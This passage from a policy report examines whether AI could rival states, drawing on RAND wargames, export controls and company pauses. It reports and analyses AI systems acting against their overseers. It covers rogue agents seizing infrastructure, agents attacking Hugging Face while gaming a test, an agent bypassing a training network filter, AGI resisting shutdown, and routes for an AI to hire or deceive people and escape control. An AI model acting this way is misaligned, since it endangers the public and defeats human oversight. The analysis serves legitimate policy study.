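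This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it skips some difficult steps. Someone would have to obtain and load the explosives, and one flaw would have to affect many kinds of machine from different makers. The paper also compares the number of robots with the number of federal employees and soldiers, but a robot vacuum cleaner can't fight a soldier effectively. The attack would do terrible damage on the first day, but by the second, people would have begun disconnecting their robots. A state, by contrast, can replace its losses and keep fighting.

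Remote takeover of robots is plausible. Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* quotes testimony that researchers had found a flaw allowing outsiders to take control of a Chinese humanoid. The witness was chairman of an American competitor, and Alias publicises its own research on robot security, so neither is neutral.

Vermeer and colleagues propose giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. They also suggest letting robots receive software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would make it much harder to take control of a whole fleet at once, though it would be less convenient. They admit there are few, if any, ways to restrict what robots can do in every setting without an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous are the ones customers pay for.

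### Why extinction is a different test

Vermeer also led RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he described in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

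Humans are hard to wipe out because they are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Vermeer thinks that even a war using every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000, and an AI would have to find them. To make the climate unsurvivable, it would have to produce huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping it. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* describes human extinction caused by AI as possible but extremely difficult, and pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

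According to the study, an AI in any of these scenarios would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get help from people or deceive them for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. The Sociable adds that, according to the study, considerable devastation would still be likely if people programmed an AI to cause it and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

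None of this settles whether AI could be a rival power. A rival needs only to do or threaten enough harm to make governments change their plans. Imperial Germany could not have killed everyone in Britain, but Crowe was still right to worry about it. However, a rival also has to last, and an AI that released a plague would lose the workers who kept its computers running.

### Electricity, chips and the people who supply them

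Suppose each of Amodei's million copies needs one advanced chip, which draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. Together they would need 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. People run the power plants and maintain the cables that supply data centers, and they can cut the power.

Cutting off an AI's chip supply would weaken it more slowly than cutting its electricity, which would work at once, at least where the attacker controlled the supply. Governments could stop an AI from getting more chips by controlling the few manufacturers that Miotti identifies, but it would keep the chips it already had. If one in ten failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be working after six years. Cutting off chips would therefore stop an AI from growing long before it disabled it.

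States depend on others too. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until 1941, and when it cut off the supply, Japan went to war partly to seize oil elsewhere. An AI that expected to lose its electricity would have a similar reason to act first. This is the power-shift problem from the bargaining model, with the AI as the declining side. But Japan had a navy it could use to seize oil, while an AI without physical force would have to persuade, pay or threaten the people who run the power station.

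### Working through people

People who take the AI-as-rival view reply that relying on humans may be enough, since most rulers rely on other people to generate their electricity. An AI that could hire an electrician to repair a transformer would not need a robot that could do it. It could earn or steal money, hire contractors who never learned who employed them, and spread its work so widely that each task looked innocent.

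Drug cartels show how much power a group can hold without a state's industry. They have no chip factories or power grids and depend on hired labour and bribed officials, yet some have survived decades of government effort to destroy them. Cartels control towns and frighten governments, but no great power plans its navy around them. A state can also tax and conscript people who dislike it, while an AI that relied on hired or deceived helpers could lose them once they understood what they were doing.

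Existing institutions might give an AI access to much more power. Suppose a government let AI systems run its procurement, draft its intelligence reports and schedule its power plants. An AI with its own aims could then use the state's power without having any of its own, by shaping what officials knew and which choices they saw. Comparing robots and reactors would not reveal such a rival, because a human would still manage every reactor. Human control would then depend on whether these managers could refuse an instruction and would know when to do so.

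### What would show the gap closing

| Component | Measurement | Sign that the gap is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled labour | Length of real tasks inside companies that AI completes 80% of the time | It rises from minutes to weeks, including tasks that need judgement |
| AI research | Speed of progress when computing power is steady and people don't choose the experiments | Progress keeps accelerating |
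| Cyber force | Success against networks with active defenders | Agents get in, stay hidden for months and return after defenders remove them |
| Industry and physical force | Hours of human upkeep for each hour that robots work | It approaches zero, and robots make their own spare parts |
| Energy and supply | How long a data centre and its power station run without staff | It rises from days to years |
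| Human helpers | Money an AI can spend and people it can hire without a human's approval | Both grow, and auditors fail to trace them |

A high score on only one measure would not be enough for AI systems and robots to match the power of a state. If AI research were fully automated but people still ran the power stations, governments could turn off even a very capable system. If robots could maintain a power station but followed their owner's orders, the threat would come from the owner.

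The measurements would also give very different amounts of warning. Factories and power stations take years to build, and satellites can see many of them. Cyber ability can jump between versions of the same model, as it did with Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The companies hold the best data on automated research, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that the public may see less of it as it becomes more important.

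## How officials respond when the attacker may be a state or an AI

A government might have to respond to an attack before it knows whether a state or an AI is behind it. RAND has run exercises on this situation with officials and analysts. The three camps also disagree about whether a government makes better decisions when it thinks of its opponent as China, as AI, or as people misusing a tool, and the exercises bear on that question.

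RAND calls these exercises "Day After" games because players face a crisis that advanced AI has just caused. Girven, who works on the series, says it aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

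The scenario opens in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but they can't tell who is responsible. The committee has to advise the president anyway, and its options include military action and shutting down digital systems.

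A week later in the story, the agencies find that AI agents nobody controls carried out the attack. The AI agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

The report's table lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups. The last group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

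### Confront China or ask for its help

Every group discussed who had most likely launched the attack, and the response participants wanted depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

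Smith and colleagues call the responses to a state attacker and to an AI attacker "mutually incompatible". The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing to coordinate an emergency shutdown.

How sure the committee should be before it acts depends on which mistake would be worse. If wrongly confronting China would do four times as much harm as wrongly cooperating with it, the committee should confront China only when it is at least 80% sure China is responsible.

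Suppose two members see the same evidence, and it is three times as likely to appear if China is responsible as it is if a rogue AI is. A member who was 80% sure it was China becomes 92% sure and votes to confront China. A member who started at 40% rises only to 67% and votes to cooperate. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree because they started with different expectations. A government that has spent years preparing for a Chinese cyberattack and none preparing for a rogue AI will probably have more members like the first.

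The United States could also make the opposite mistake and blame a rogue AI for an attack that China had launched. Beijing would have every reason to encourage that belief if it were guilty, and it would also blame a rogue AI if it were innocent. To prove its innocence, it might have to open its networks and AI laboratories to American investigators, which would give away secrets. Japan had a similar problem in 1904, when it could not prove its strength to Russia without spoiling its war plan.

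Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis. It would help the two sides coordinate, and officials who already knew each other might be quicker to believe an unwelcome message. It would be less helpful for establishing who was responsible for an attack, unless both sides were willing to exchange evidence as well as assurances.

The attacker could also be a Chinese military system that has escaped its operators, which would combine the two cases. Participants touched on this when they asked for a way to tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one. Beijing would be to blame for the attack but would also know the most about how to stop it. American officials might be furious with Beijing and still need the system's code from it the same day. To choose a policy, the committee therefore has to know both who built the AI and whether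 the builder can still switch it off.

Participants wanted the government to be able to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly but were unsure who would do this. Most of the experts work at AI companies, and the government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this concern. Much of what outsiders know about the agents' reasons comes from records at OpenAI, which gave investigators access. A Chinese laboratory might be less helpful to the US government, as might an American laboratory to the Chinese government.

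### Steps that help whoever did it

Participants called some measures "no-regret" responses because they seemed worth taking whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

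"No-regret" overstates how safe some of these measures are. A data centre that might be infected might also be running a hospital's records, and participants asked for better estimates of what their emergency measures would do to the economy. Measures taken before a crisis fit the label better, such as the backup systems participants wanted for finance, food and health care. In one run, participants pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks needed to organise a response, so the government would also want a separate, secure way to communicate.

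In every run, participants wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and where, and they would need cooperation from the companies that made and ran them, including foreign companies. Some participants thought off-switches would have to be physically built into machines, because a compromised machine might ignore a software command. Two groups discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. An attacker who gained control of the switches could cause much of the damage they were meant to prevent.

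Participants favoured more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones, because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. This makes sense if AI agents are copying themselves across the world, since they spread to more machines every hour. If the attacker is a state, haste is more dangerous because the response may target the wrong country.

Faster attacks would add to the pressure. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Army exercise held that May with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, set during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027, an adversary used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than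 in peacetime. Handing more of the defence to machines may block more attacks, but it will also leave commanders less time to find out who is attacking before their own side does something it can't undo.

The public might also act without waiting for the government. Some participants thought a large enough threat would justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed this agreed only that the government would need a clear message.

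### An opponent that does not speak

In the second turn, the rogue AI made no demands and answered no messages. Participants tried to judge its goals and said they needed to understand its motives and psychology better to communicate with it. They also wanted to capture copies of it for study, and they wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that existed mostly in computer networks.

Asking about an AI's psychology is sensible if the AI has aims of its own, because the committee could not offer it a bargain of the kind Goldstein describes without some idea of what it wanted. But the question may also mislead officials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and an official would have learned more on the first day by asking what task they had been given than by asking whether they hated humanity. A large number of agents may also have no leader and no common goal,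 in which case a deal with one would not bind the rest.

Participants in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue AI too, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. These weapons disable electronics over a wide area, presumably including much of what people would need to recover. RAND has since published a study of technical options for countering a rogue AI.

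Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. Knowing who the attacker was would then keep the United States from fighting the wrong opponent, but it might not help much otherwise. This is one reason they strongly emphasized preparing beforehand.

### When the opponent is China

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, which begins with China and involves no attack. US intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to try to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

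Over six runs, participants disagreed about what to do, and their views matched the division between the camps quite closely. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. All of them had the same facts about China, so knowing that China was the rival did not determine which policy they favoured.

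The Cyber Surprise scenario in *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* has a more threatening opening. US intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair flaws in software. American spies, who relied on such flaws to get into Chinese networks, begin to lose access. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it. The attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

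Many participants in its six sessions wanted to escalate. They suggested sabotaging the Chinese system or using America's remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it".

If LING MAO had escaped, sabotage could have been a serious mistake. It would not have removed copies already elsewhere, and it might have damaged a tool China needed to repair its own networks. Participants knew they lacked proof, yet many were still prepared to act. They may have suspected China more strongly because the story opened with a description of what China could do. But they also faced a shrinking window of opportunity, which in the bargaining model gives the declining side a reason to strike no matter who carried out the latest attack. The sessions don't show how much each factor mattered.

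| Exercise | Runs | Opponent in the scenario | What participants favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Unknown, then rogue AI agents | Confronting China if it was responsible, working with it if an AI was |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Probably China, but never confirmed | Sabotage, or using access to Chinese networks before it was lost |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China, as a competitor | Getting ahead of China, or reaching an understanding with it |
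| Societal Warfare | 7 | China | Identifying the attacker faster and responding jointly with allies |

Attribution can be hard even when no AI is acting for itself. In the Societal Warfare games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. A government in that position might blame its own citizens for a foreign power's actions, or treat real grievances as a foreign plot.

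Other exercises have also cast people as the attackers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND's European arm developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to respond to criminals who were exploiting an advanced model. In Washington, the think tank CSIS held an exercise with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026, with China as the attacker. CSIS's *Red Kraken* introduces the exercise by citing the attack on Hugging Face and a speech by Xi Jinping about China's place in a new AI order as "harbingers". An American company's AI agents carried out the Hugging Face attack. It is reasonable to infer that Chinese hackers could soon use similar agents, but an exercise about China gives legislators no practice at responding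 to the kind of attack that had just occurred.

### What the exercises cannot show

In these exercises, notetakers recorded what participants discussed and what they wished they had, and RAND's analysts looked for common themes. This helps find gaps in a government's plans, and it shows that officials' beliefs about the attacker change what they want to do. None of the exercises measured whether participants' decisions were good, so the results don't show which belief would leave the country safer.

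Four runs of Robot Insurgency are also very few. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, and even that is a small sample. If only 47% of all possible groups would react to Robot Insurgency in a certain way, four groups chosen at random would still all react that way about one time in twenty. RAND's groups were not chosen at random, though, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs.

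RAND chose participants for their experience in AI policy or national security, or because other experts or invitees recommended them. People who accept an invitation to a game about AGI are presumably quicker than most officials to suspect an AI. A real committee might take much longer, so the exercise may make cooperation look easier to reach than it would be.

In the scenario's second turn, a briefer tells the committee that rogue agents carried out the attack, and nobody has to wonder whether the intelligence is wrong. In a real crisis, one agency might blame China while another blamed an AI, and the president might send ships towards Taiwan before they agreed. A future exercise could usefully name the wrong culprit first and measure how long the committee took to change course.

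Comparing Robot Insurgency with the games about China can't isolate the effect of the attacker's identity, because the games start differently. One begins with deaths in Los Angeles, another with a spending plan, and another with spies losing their access. A better test would give many groups the same first turn, then randomly tell each one that the attacker was China, an AI or still unknown. RAND's published plans are more modest and include repeating Robot Insurgency with better attribution tools or better-protected infrastructure, to find out which would help most.

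RAND says it paid for the Robot Insurgency work from its own income and from gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have funded efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Donations seem more likely to affect which crises RAND studies than what participants say in them, since a donor who didn't take rogue AI seriously would probably have funded a different game. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large even though it is unclear how it would arise.

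### Planning for several threats at once

If officials can't know in advance who the attacker will be, they can try to avoid a strategy that works against only one. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd took this approach in a February 2025 paper, which sets out five hard national security problems that AGI could create:

1. A country might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon" that gives it a decisive military advantage.
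2. AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by making one economy much stronger.
3. It might help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems might act for themselves, outside human control.
5. The pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, and could cause a war even if nobody succeeded in building it.

Of the dangers on the list, people who see China as the rival worry most about wonder weapons and the balance of power, while those who see AI as the rival worry about systems that act for themselves. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mitre also warned lawmakers that in an extreme case an AGI could resist being turned off.

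In an interview with RAND, Mitre said a sensible strategy should "not over-optimize for any one" of the problems. A government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would make sense if the only aim were to stay ahead, but it might provoke China into racing and make the world less stable. A moratorium would address the danger of a rogue AI, but China or another country might use the time to take the lead.

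This is a good way to expose the drawbacks of a policy that its supporters present as obvious, but it is less helpful for choosing between policies. A president who accepts that all five problems are real still has to decide whether to fund the project, and that depends on how likely each problem is and how bad it would be. At a minimum, Mitre recommends that officials understand what current AI can do and that the military's cyber operators work with the best models. The strength of this recommendation is that few people in any camp would object to it, but it postpones the hardest choices.

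RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) considers what the five problems mean for relations with Beijing and argues that AGI will give the United States and China reasons both to fight and to cooperate. Both would want to avoid a war started by miscalculation, and neither could manage misuse of AGI or runaway agents alone. Their leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The paper treats this as somewhat encouraging but warns that further progress will need deliberate diplomacy. Participants in Robot Insurgency had to choose between confrontation and cooperation within a single meeting, but a government can do some of both over several years, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

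Frelinger and Mueller apply similar reasoning to the pace of AI. They judge a measure by whether it averts disaster and keeps options open whatever course AI takes, and their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile two camps, which Fudan University's Chinese summary of the paper (2026) describes as one that wants rapid progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. The paper argues that humanity can enjoy the benefits of AI only if people can coexist with AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and if competing states have security arrangements that keep the world stable enough to make this possible.

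The argument gives each side a reason to care about the other's problem. Governments that fear an attack will be reluctant to slow down and make AI safe, and AI that nobody controls would make any security arrangement between those governments worthless. However, not everyone will accept the argument's starting point. MIRI does not think that people could coexist with a superintelligence built by current methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool and would question why anyone needs to coexist with it.

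Agreement on the two conditions also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. To build safe AI together, the United States and China would have to show each other how their systems work, and each would learn how to attack or copy the other's systems. A committee responding to 26 deaths in Los Angeles would face the same conflict and have only hours to resolve it.

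## How the framings shape government policy

Outside a wargame, officials seldom have to prove who the opponent is before they act. They usually justify AI policies by citing China or, more recently, AI itself. The stated reason may not be why the policy exists. It helps to check whether the policy changed when the stated reason did, and whether the argument would still hold without the rival.

### China as the reason

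The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". It aims to speed up innovation, build data centres and the power supply they need, and get other countries to adopt American technology. A president unconcerned about China might want much of this for the sake of growth. The plan also recommends research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks, so it evidently treats the race as compatible with attention to the risks of AI itself.

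Rivalry matters more in the argument over state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to sustain American dominance in AI through light national rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that the president has no power to cancel state laws.

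The administration is asking for a single national AI law with light requirements. Companies would prefer one law to fifty even without the rivalry with China. But a strict national law would also end the patchwork of state laws, so the argument for light requirements relies on that rivalry. Abiri's evidence that leads in AI are short-lived therefore weakens only that argument, not the one for a national law.

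Congress may separate the two demands. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal one. Companies would then have to meet a national minimum and could still face fifty different, stricter state laws.

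### Selling chips and withholding them

Export controls are a better test of the China argument, because they reduce American companies' sales. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing the chips' use in weapons and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said a month earlier that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

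In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip less powerful than its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rivalry alone can't explain the change, since China was as much a rival as before. Money was presumably part of the reason. Supporters of such sales had also argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so officials can use rivalry with China to justify either withholding chips or selling them.

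Trump has since suggested that China might buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This is close to the approach Sullivan had abandoned. If the best chips doubled in performance every two years, a buyer two to three years behind would get chips with 35% to 50% of the best performance, but could make up much of the difference by buying more of them.

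On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese firms that cannot buy this computing power from renting it abroad.

This makes sense if China is the rival, but it would have made just as much sense a year earlier. In the meantime, on 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the scandal led both parties to criticise how the administration policed chip sales, and prompted a push for stricter controls in the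 year-end defence bill.

Rivalry with China explains why the United States has chip controls, but it explains much less about why the latest rule appeared the week it did and went no further. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Trump, who was about to visit Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, reportedly put off tougher limits and told reporters that nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there".

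It is also unclear whether either policy is working. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, selling chips to China has not kept it dependent on them, and withholding them gives it another reason to become self-sufficient.

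### AI as the reason

AI companies have acted on fear of AI itself more clearly than anyone else. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

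In September OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press reports disagreed about which actions by the company's own agents had prompted it. The Press Trust of India tied the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

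The close timing makes these incidents a convincing cause, and the companies bore the losses from the pauses. But the losses from the early pauses were fairly small. If OpenAI's progress had stopped completely for two weeks, at a time when METR's time horizon was doubling every 131 days, its models would have ended up with horizons about 7% shorter than otherwise. A company can accept a setback of that size without having decided that safety matters more than winning.

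Amodei also changed his position. In January he had called it untenable to slow AI substantially. In September his *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate on how fast they advance, and asked governments to cooperate globally. By then AI agents had attacked real organisations, and he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, which it could do alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

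Coordinating on pace is harder, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that the senators' effort had taken on new significance as the argument over AI safety grew. An exemption might let companies agree to go slowly enough to be safe. It might also let them fix prices or keep out newcomers, so someone outside the industry would have to check their agreements.

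Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek to add language on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act. Representative Yassamin Ansari went further, calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang, one of the three people who proposed deterring AI projects by sabotage, now finds it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

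By the end of November Congress had passed neither proposal. Fear of China had produced binding export rules, while fear of AI had mostly produced voluntary pauses and promises. This difference may reflect the legal powers available to presidents rather than which danger officials take more seriously. Presidents have powers to restrict what companies sell to a foreign adversary, and can use them within days, but they have few powers designed for a dangerous program that an American company trains and runs at home. An official who wants to restrict AI quickly therefore has a practical reason to describe the danger as coming from China.

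The administration made at least one exception when it required companies to limit their models' cyber abilities before release. So officials who oppose regulation in principle will restrict a model when they can picture how it could be used in an attack.

### The defence bills

The defence authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that now exist, including AGI, and study what adversaries are doing to develop them. Its report is due in early 2027. Congress thus asked a single group to consider both the AI and the foreign states that might build it. This is a sensible way to avoid deciding too early which is the rival, though requiring a committee is one of the easiest steps Congress can take in response to a danger.

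The bills for 2027 mix the framings less deliberately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the adversaries behind its recommendations. It also describes technology as a change in how wars are fought, but does not list AI as an adversary.

MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version of the authorization bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. An air force deals with faulty engines in the same way, so the programme fits the view that AI is a technology, not a rival, better than it fits either of the other two. It would also be useful to someone who thought AI systems might have motives.

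MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes a more ambitious Senate version. It would direct the Pentagon to make AI agents available throughout the department and let it create a separate combatant command for autonomous systems. If negotiators kept the main provisions of both versions, the Pentagon would give AI agents much more work while still setting up a way to record their failures.

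Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill containing these provisions in July because of Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not because of AI. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026).

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

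This applies the logic of the race to a safety policy, although the competitor is another company and need not be Chinese. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since if a careful company stops while others continue, the most advanced AI may end up with less careful ones. But at most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so if every company adopted this rule, none would have to pause in a close race.

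Six months later Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. The pause counts in its favour but doesn't replace the promise. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would be expensive, and going several weeks without the riskier training environments probably wasn't that expensive.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

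The accord puts responsibility on the owners, as Khlaaf and other critics of the phrase "rogue AI" would want, but it gives no one the power to punish an owner who ignores it. This would be an odd response if Trump saw AI mainly as a danger in itself, because he would be trusting the companies whose agents had just escaped. It makes more sense as an attempt to answer public alarm without slowing the companies down, though this is an inference from the accord's terms.

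Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a small group of officials whose name was modeled on the Space Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump's post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), puts American leadership first and protecting Americans second.

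The group's charter includes work that the post does not mention. The group will review how the government learns about AI breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to respond better using existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

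Clayton combines the two framings. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" because coming second would increase the risks from adversaries, and being first would help the United States deal with them. Bessent similarly says American laboratories' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The argument is good on adversaries, but it leaves out the chance that hurrying makes an accident more likely. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this matters. A rival getting there first counts as one unit of harm.

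| Pace | Chance a rival is first | Chance of losing control | Expected harm if losing control is as bad as losing the race | Expected harm if it is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 15% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Careful | 40% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With these chances, the United States should hurry only if losing control would be less than twice as bad as losing the race. Clayton could reply that a country with a comfortable lead has time to slow down near the end, as Zweibelson and Amodei also hope. But somebody must decide when the lead is comfortable, and officials who worry most about coming second may never think it is.

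### One dialogue with two names

On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, taking the American one from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

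| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text doesn't use it. The American term is less alarming than it looks, because Trump dislikes the word "AI" and his administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, presumably including chatbots. A jump in mentions of superintelligence in the autumn of 2026 would therefore be a misleading measure of official fear.

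China's official documents describe AI in several ways. The 2017 directive called it a focus of international competition. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Beijing said that AI should stay under human control and objected to countries using technological monopolies to hold others back. In September 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework whose list of possible risks includes AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. That description is closer to the AI-as-rival view than anything in Trump's AI Action Plan.

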